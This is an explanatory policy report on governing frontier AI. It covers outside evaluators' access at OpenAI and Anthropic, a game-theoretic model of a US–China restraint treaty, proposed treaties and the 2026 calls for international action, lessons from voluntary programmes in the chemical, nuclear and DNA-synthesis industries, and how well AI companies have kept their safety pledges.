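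| Evaluator and host | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to that of internal risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
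| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI approves the staff; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its priorities within the access that OpenAI agrees to |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

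Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage the people most likely to reveal a problem. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

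METR's work at OpenAI will also be narrower than METR proposed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for outside assessment but not employee-level access.

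Some of the terms do give evaluators leverage. Transluce will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so managers cannot keep them from the committee. Its pilot will not end until January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment early that year, but have not settled the details.

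## The case for an international treaty

Outside evaluators can warn a company that its model is dangerous, but the company may fall behind less cautious competitors if it holds the model back. Similarly, a government can pass laws that slow its own developers but not those abroad. Supporters of a treaty conclude that restraint has to be mutual and binding enough for each side to rely on.

Supporters of a treaty also argue that models built in one country can harm people in others. Someone could use a model built in California to attack a hospital network on another continent. Most countries have no frontier developer of their own to regulate. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued that safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. CeSIA (2025), a French centre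 for AI safety, claimed that only an international agreement can ensure AI is safe.

Governments have some power on their own. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, called on every country to license AI companies and exclude from its market those that fail basic safety requirements. This would give leverage even to countries without AI developers, but it would not stop a pathogen made abroad from spreading.

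### What a country risks by slowing alone

Many people believe that a pause would give China an advantage, as Fortune (2026) noted in July. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to quantify this concern by modeling a leading country and a follower six months behind. The model's inputs, some of which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are illustrative, not measurements.

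If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and that source shrinks as the gap closes. A leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year before the follower catches up. Slowing down without stopping can be worse than doing nothing. In one version of the model, a national ceiling on risk cuts the chance that the leader's own programme causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up just when the models are most dangerous.

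In the model, a treaty adds little to a short pause. A 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27% if both countries pause and to 29% if only the leader does. A treaty matters for longer pauses, which the leader cannot manage alone. A 24-month pause by both countries lowers the chance to 7%, assuming that the first country to finish developing the most advanced AI can end the danger from both programmes. Without this assumption the chance is 79%, so a treaty would also have to settle what each side may do after the pause.

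Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that the United States might not need an agreement if export controls on chips and very strong security preserved its lead in AI. It could then control frontier development through its own laws, at least for a while.

### A race between two states

Gan's model of an agreement has two countries, each of which can restrain its AI programme or race. The payoffs are:

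| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| **A races** | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. A country that races alone wins all the control, and otherwise the two share it equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs follow:

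- both restrain: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- race alone: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- restrain alone: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6
- both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

A does better by racing whether B shows restraint (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both showed restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, but any payoffs in the same order produce the same dilemma.

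Detection can change the result. Suppose that A catches a secret violation in time with probability q and resumes its own programme, which leaves B with 1.0 instead of 3.2. B has no reason to cheat if

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q ≤ 2.5, so q ≥ 32%.

Penalties lower the detection rate an agreement needs. If sanctions reduce a detected violator's payoff by a further 1.3, the required rate falls to 20%. So inspectors who miss most violations could still deter a government that weighs gains and losses this way.

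However, deterrence is a weaker standard than prevention. With a 32% chance of detection, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Inspections also cost money, and by Gan's figures, the most extensive inspections either country would pay for have about a 49% chance of catching a violation in time. That may be too low for an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe.

The threat to resume racing also has to be believable. It is believable in the table, because 1.0 is better than 0.6. But when Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader would rather stay paused than join a race that would probably end in disaster. No amount of monitoring then deters the follower until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. This favours penalties such as trade restrictions, which a country can impose without taking that risk.

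The agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time because both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so a violator that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's main example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. The other side then has less time to respond and needs more monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the price of monitoring extends that limit to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends the 19-month limit to about 25 months. Gan presents these figures as consequences of the chosen inputs, not as forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

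Now suppose that each side prefers restraint whenever the other restrains, perhaps because it thinks one racing country is as likely to cause a catastrophe as two. Raising the risk from one racer to 40% in Gan's formula cuts the payoff for racing alone to 2.2 and for restraining alone to 0.4. A country that expects its rival to restrain now does best by restraining too (2.5 against 2.2), so neither gains by cheating.

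Both could still end up racing out of fear, because 1.0 is better than 0.4. If p is the chance that the other side restrains, a country should restrain when

2.5p + 0.4(1 − p) ≥ 2.2p + 1.0(1 − p), so p ≥ 67%.

If neither government thinks it could win a race safely, a treaty would mainly serve to reassure each that the other had stopped. Inspections would help with this, but penalties would matter less, and even a non-binding promise might be enough if both sides believed it. The case for binding terms is therefore strongest if at least one government thinks it could win safely. Inspections would be useful in either case, because governments may misjudge each other's beliefs.

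### The main proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a draft agreement in 2025 to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than outside researchers estimate GPT-4 required, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a similar prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe, but it does not describe a system of inspection.

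The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* allows development to go much further. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

A nonproliferation bargain would offer countries something in return for restraint. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs, such as advanced chips, to non-members.

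Others want an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Hatz traces one such proposal to Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who joins | Who inspects | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | A technical body that tracks chips and checks their use | Sanctions first; sabotage or military action against AI hardware as a last resort |
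| *Plan A* | Development beyond the level of top human experts, from 2035 to 2040 | The United States and China | Inspectors who count chips and audit data centres | In Gan's model, the other side resumes development |
| "Chips for Peace" | Risky development, through each member's own laws | States willing to regulate frontier AI | Each member supervises its own developers | Countries outside the arrangement lose access to essential inputs |
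| An IAEA-style agency | Nothing until states agree on standards or thresholds | Potentially all UN members | The agency | Depends on the treaty behind it |

MIRI's limit applies long before a model becomes superintelligent, which leaves a wide margin for error. Enforcing it would also stop much ordinary AI development. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, the limit would have to fall. The proposal's last resort is dangerous because an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war.

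*Plan A* gives up less of the technology's benefit, but it requires two rivals to pause for five years when their models are already extremely capable. In Gan's main example, even a three-year pause becomes too expensive to monitor after 19 months. Cheaper inspections and shared safety research would help, and the two governments would probably need both.

"Chips for Peace" gives countries without frontier developers a reason to join, but it could also leave a small group of rich states in control. Hatz cites a similar objection to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union saw that plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Some researchers have revived the more radical idea behind it and want an international body to control the most dangerous AI work itself.

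An IAEA-style agency could support any of these agreements but cannot replace them. The IAEA can report a violation because states have promised in a treaty not to divert nuclear material to weapons. Without a comparable promise on AI, inspectors could describe a model's capabilities but could not conclude that a country had broken a rule.

### The 2026 calls for international action

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), all 1,134 of its first signatories worked at companies building frontier models, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. They were concerned about AI systems that automate the development of further AI, and asked for a new approach to regulation and for tools that could slow this process. Fortune reported that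 they wanted international coordination in building those tools. Such tools would let governments slow development later, but the signatories asked for much less than a treaty that commits governments to do so.

In September, a group of governments made a broader appeal. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. The text, which Stubb's office published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

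1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region gain access to expertise.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

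The 22 first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) likened the proposed institution to the IAEA, but the governments promised only to support exploring it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

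The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* reported that nine more countries signed soon afterwards. On 28 October, leaders from 31 countries met online to discuss what to do next. Wong suggested a pilot programme for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses, as airlines and regulators do in aviation. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reported that experts from interested countries were to consider international mechanisms. An incident-reporting scheme could begin without the two leading AI powers and might later supply evidence for a treaty, but it would not by itself restrain a developer.

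On 13 October, around 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of significant incidents. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and that developers should at first keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks.

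The organisers of an earlier campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), count more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They wanted governments to agree on prohibited risks by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). By early December 2026, governments had not done so.

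### Why existing instruments do not limit frontier development

The Council of Europe's convention is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI. Article 16 requires members to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but leaves the decision to each member. The convention sets no limit on a model's capabilities or the computing power a developer may use. Its exemptions for defence and most research would also let a government ratify it and keep racing to build more capable AI.

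Political declarations have attracted the main rivals more easily. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023. They promised to cooperate on understanding risks and to develop policies based on them, but accepted that national approaches might differ, as Computer Weekly noted. The Seoul Declaration of 2024, published by the UK government, calls for more cooperation on safety research, innovation and access to AI but, like the Bletchley Declaration, does not oblige anyone to stop building a model.

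In the Paris call of 9 November 2026, companies made more specific promises, such as allowing some independent testing and shutting down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the governments behind it, and names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties.

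The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Tribune's columnist observed that they had not made clear which incidents would justify using it. Governments have so far agreed on principles and ways to exchange information, which leave each country free to keep developing AI. A limit on development would require them to choose a threshold, let others check compliance and accept consequences for crossing it.

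## Voluntary programmes in other hazardous industries

With no treaty or strong national law, frontier AI companies largely regulate themselves. Chemical companies, nuclear operators and biologists have also tried self-regulation. The best evidence comes from the chemical industry, because a US law has required plants to report their toxic releases since 1987, whether or not they joined a voluntary programme.

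### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the following years Americans lost confidence in the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so a careful firm could do little to protect its own reputation.

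The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded with Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes described activities and left the results to each company. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but never did, and competition law limited its other penalties.

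King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then measured how far a plant's emissions differed from the level predicted by its size and type of product. Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in their line of business. After joining, they improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members did.

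The difference also appears when each group is compared with its own past. After 1989, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by about 2. Non-members may have sped up more because the programme drew critics' attention to them. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could have cited a large improvement that had little to do with its programme.

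King and Lenox are more confident that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement than that it made them worse. Members' slower relative improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported more carefully.

Selection effects could have biased the comparison in either direction. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias by using pressures that affect a company's decision to join but not the emissions of the plant under study. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but would not directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. With data up to 2001, they found no reduction in pollution per employee, and in several versions of the analysis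 toxic air pollution rose by 7–9%. They later published an estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found a better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. A second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry, while routine emissions attract less attention.

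From 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, tried to fix the lack of inspection by requiring independent auditors to certify every member. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

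Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) suggest why in an earlier draft of the emissions study. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but the standard did not require any particular level of emissions. Government rules also covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do much of the same work.

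### The 33/50 Program

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 Program in 1991. Participating companies set their own targets, reported their own releases and faced no penalty for falling short. According to EPA's *The 33/50 Program*, national releases and transfers of the 17 chemicals fell by 824 million pounds, or 55%, between 1988 and 1995, against a goal of 50%.

This total includes reductions by companies that never joined and reductions from the three years before the programme began. In 1994 GAO's *Toxic Substances*, a report by Congress's auditors, attributed 26% of the reductions so far to non-participants and found that 40% had happened before the programme existed. These groups may overlap, so cuts that participants made after the programme began account for between 34% and 60% of the reductions. Participants would have made some of those cuts anyway. Two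 of the 17 chemicals, for instance, damage the ozone layer, and governments were already phasing them out under the Montreal Protocol.

Researchers still disagree about whether the programme caused the rest of the reductions. An EPA working paper (2016) summarises the dispute. In 1999 Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found that participants had cut their emissions by more than non-participants. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna later found little evidence of a difference, and pointed out that participants could count earlier reductions towards their goals. According to Innes and Sam (2008), Vidovic and Khanna argue that the effect in the 1999 study disappears once the analysis allows for changes over time that affected participants and non-participants alike.

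Company totals can also mislead, because a company might enrol only some of its plants. In Vidovic and Khanna's *Re-evaluating the success of the EPA's 33/50 program*, the more polluting plants within a firm were more likely to take part. But Vidovic and colleagues list several studies, including Innes and Sam's, that found voluntary programmes effective. The evidence supports a modest effect at most, well below the 55% decline that the EPA reported. Researchers can estimate the effect only because the reporting law covered participants and non-participants alike. The publicity created by that law may itself have caused some of the decline.

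### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators realised that one company's mistake could ruin them all, and that year they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes INPO's founding chairman as saying that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

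Every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO and agrees to meet its standards for running plants safely. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other operators inspects each plant and rates it. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of people who understand the problem and could suffer from it. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

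If these pressures fail, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has the power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that one of those cases ended in a shutdown order. Joseph Rees, whose *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard study of INPO, believes INPO greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He later called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox add that cooperation was easier because the industry had few companies and regulation limited competition between them.

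However, Rees's detailed history of INPO cannot show how US plants would have performed without it, because every operator joined at about the same time, leaving no outsiders for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger identify this as a general problem in industries with few companies. The NRC also tightened its own rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but nobody has separated its share from the regulator's. Researchers could compare plants that INPO inspected early with those it reached later, if it released the ratings from its first years.

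Peer inspection can also miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over years in which both INPO and the NRC inspected the plant.

### Restraint and screening in biology

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new toxins, drug resistance or genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. US government guidelines followed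 in 1976.

Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium, so although no clear breach came to light, one could have gone unnoticed. The main sanction was the disapproval of colleagues and funders. The request had several advantages over a pledge to pause frontier AI. It specified which experiments to avoid and lasted only months, few laboratories could do the work, and most of those depended on public grants. Asilomar is good evidence that a small profession can pause briefly, but weak evidence of whether companies would give up large revenues for years.

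Companies that make DNA to order face more commercial pressure. A customer submits a genetic sequence online and receives the physical DNA, which could include parts of a dangerous virus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) describes two voluntary standards, one from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and one from the International Organization for Standardization. Companies that follow them compare each order with lists of dangerous organisms and, if they find a match, check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order the sequence. Many companies check neither orders nor customers, and no authority enforces the standards.

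Testers have got past these checks or found that there were none. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address, and in 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed how easily they could order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. These tests reveal gaps, but nobody knows how many malicious orders screening has stopped or deterred.

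Partial participation helps less in DNA screening than in a pollution programme. If companies responsible for 90% of a pollutant halve their emissions, the total falls by 45% even if the rest do nothing. But if nine of ten DNA suppliers refuse a dangerous order, the customer can go to the tenth. A customer can also split an order between suppliers so that each fragment looks harmless, or make short sequences on a benchtop machine. Berman argues that voluntary screening is useful only as a temporary measure, and wants governments to require it by law and through a binding international agreement.

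### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Andrew King, whose research is among the main evidence against Responsible Care, still thinks voluntary regulation must be part of solving global problems, because companies can act where governments cannot. But he said in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that it will work only if outsiders reward effective programmes and punish ineffective ones. The table compares frontier AI in December 2026 with the programmes that relied on continuing membership or adherence.

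| | Does one firm's accident hurt the others? | Inspection | Cost of exclusion | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Yes, especially after Bhopal | Self-assessment, then audits of management systems from 2005 | Low, and the association expelled nobody | Strong environmental laws, but separate from the programme |
| INPO | Yes | Teams that include staff from other operators | High | The NRC can close a plant |
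| DNA synthesis screening | Probably | No compulsory inspection under the voluntary standards | Low, because customers can buy from companies that don't screen | Few countries have issued even official guidance |
| Frontier AI | Uncertain | Outside evaluators at some companies, with audits due under the White House Accord | Low | Stronger in the European Union than in the United States |

Companies have a reason to police each other when one firm's mistake harms them all. Barnett and King cite a study in which General Motors lost more market value than Ford or Chrysler when either of those companies recalled cars. Their own research found that accidents at one chemical company did more harm to the others after the Bhopal disaster, and less after Responsible Care began. This reduction in harm helped the industry, but it may have weakened members' reason to police one another.

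A serious AI accident could lead to strict rules for every developer, or it could send customers to a rival that looks safer. Researchers could find out whether rivals lose or gain by tracking their share prices, sales and funding terms after an incident, and comparing them with those of technology companies that do not build frontier models. If rivals usually gain, they have little financial reason to expose one another's problems early.

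**Inspection.** Frontier AI has early forms of inspection. METR's staff at Anthropic have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. This arrangement is closer to INPO's approach than to Responsible Care's self-assessments. The audits under the White House Accord look more like the certification that Responsible Care introduced in 2005, because they test whether a company's controls work as the company intended. The studies of the chemical industry give little reason to expect such audits to reduce harm unless the signatories also agree on a demanding common standard.

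Evaluators could test whether the audits help by running the same attacks on the safeguards of signatories and non-signatories before and after the audits begin. Counting serious accidents would be less informative because there are so few companies. Suppose six developers had a total of 12 serious accidents a year, and the number fell to nine after their first audits. Even if the underlying rate had stayed at 12, chance alone would produce nine or fewer in about one year out of four. Compulsory reports of near misses would give researchers more data, as toxic-release reports did for the chemical industry.

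David Sacks's preferred model is the film industry's ratings body, which King and Lenox's paper also mentions as a possible source of independent oversight. Film raters can judge a film by watching it, but an AI evaluator may need internal records and weeks of testing to find out what an AI model can do, and the company controls access to both.

**Exclusion.** A developer that lost its place in the Accord would still have its models, staff and customers. Expulsion would be a stronger penalty if insurers charged former members higher premiums, or if governments bought AI only from members in good standing. Berman proposes using public contracts and funding in a similar way to make DNA companies screen their orders. Nvidia, which signed the Accord, could in theory refuse to sell chips to a developer that broke it, but that might violate competition law. For risks that one developer could create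 alone, exclusion also has to stop the outsider from building the dangerous model, which no voluntary group of companies can do reliably.

INPO had a credible threat of regulation behind it because it could refer a stubborn operator to an agency with the power to close its plant. The Accord's signatories face no such agency in the United States, where the administration wants a "minimally burdensome" framework. European rules and state laws in California and New York put more pressure on them. Researchers could measure the effect of this pressure by comparing how carefully the same company tests models that these laws cover and similar models that they do not, before and after the legal duties begin. If testing improves only for the covered models, the laws probably caused most of the improvement.

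## Whether AI companies have kept their pledges

Researchers could test Responsible Care because the law made chemical plants report their toxic releases. AI companies publish much less about their testing and security, and they largely choose what to publish. The evidence on whether they have kept their pledges therefore comes mostly from the companies' own documents, along with a few decisions that outsiders could observe, such as the training pauses of 2026.

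### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments on what they had published by 31 December 2024. For each of the 30 indicators, two researchers independently looked for a document from the company showing that it had done what it promised. They gave a one if they found enough evidence and a zero if not, and they ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The two disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, largely because the commitments were vague and some companies published much more detail than others. The whole team then settled those scores.

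The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better.

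| Commitment | Average score | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Half the companies made no audio or image models, so most of them met the indicators automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described their models' capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority |
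| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Seven companies documented internal red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk that the pledge named |
| AI for problems such as cancer | 35% | No company showed that it had helped citizens understand the technology |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
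| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper gives two average scores for protecting model weights, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. They differ because one chart gives Palantir, a data analysis company, full marks, while the text lists it among the 11 companies that scored zero. The scores in the text average about 17%.

A score of zero does not prove a company broke its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but not disclose how, since the details could help a thief. But each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so Wang and colleagues think the others could probably disclose more without weakening their defences. Some signatories develop few models of their own and have little to protect.

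A score of one does not prove that a company behaved well. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment did not explain what protecting children required. In other cases they rejected companies' claims, such as Salesforce's claim about its rewards for people who report security flaws, because Salesforce did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

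The scores also cannot show whether the pledge caused the companies' behavior, and market pressure explains some of the high scores. A company that wants to sell a model will describe the model's capabilities even if it never promised the White House it would.

Companies have made some progress since 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The forum reported in February 2026 that its members had done so, but did not specify which companies had shared what. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. It also indicated that outside testers finished their work only after the model had been in broad internal use for a period.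 This timing is compatible with a promise to test before release, but it leaves the risks of internal use largely unexamined.

### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published frameworks, according to METR (2025): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

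The other eight had still not met the pledge by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute found in its July 2026 index that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. The commitments set no penalty for failing to publish one.

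The Seoul commitments are better evidence than the White House commitments that a pledge can lead to action. Several companies had published frameworks before Seoul, beginning with Anthropic in September 2023, but METR's first comparison, in 2024, covered only three companies, and its second covered twelve. Companies may have been preparing for regulation, since the European Union had already adopted its AI Act, but the twelve frameworks came before the EU's code of practice and California's law, both from later in 2025. Among the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades, five of the seven signatories have a framework, and the two non-signatories, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, do not. That fits the claim that the pledge helped, but both non-signatories are Chinese, and no Chinese signatory has published a framework either.

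In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded how much the twelve frameworks promise. They did this for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, using 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

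A company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, higher than any single company did. For example, if one company scored 60% on setting thresholds and zero on audits, and another scored the reverse, each would average 30%, but a third that copied the better half of each would score 60%. The comparison weakens the excuse that AI is too new for stronger promises, because at least one company has already made each of them. The gap was widest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The median governance score was 20%, against 75% for the best practices combined. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

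These percentages measure the quality of companies' written frameworks, not how the companies behave. A company with a weak framework could still have careful engineers, and managers could ignore an impressive one. But weak wording makes conduct harder to judge. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development. A company could keep such a promise by briefly considering a pause and then continuing development. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

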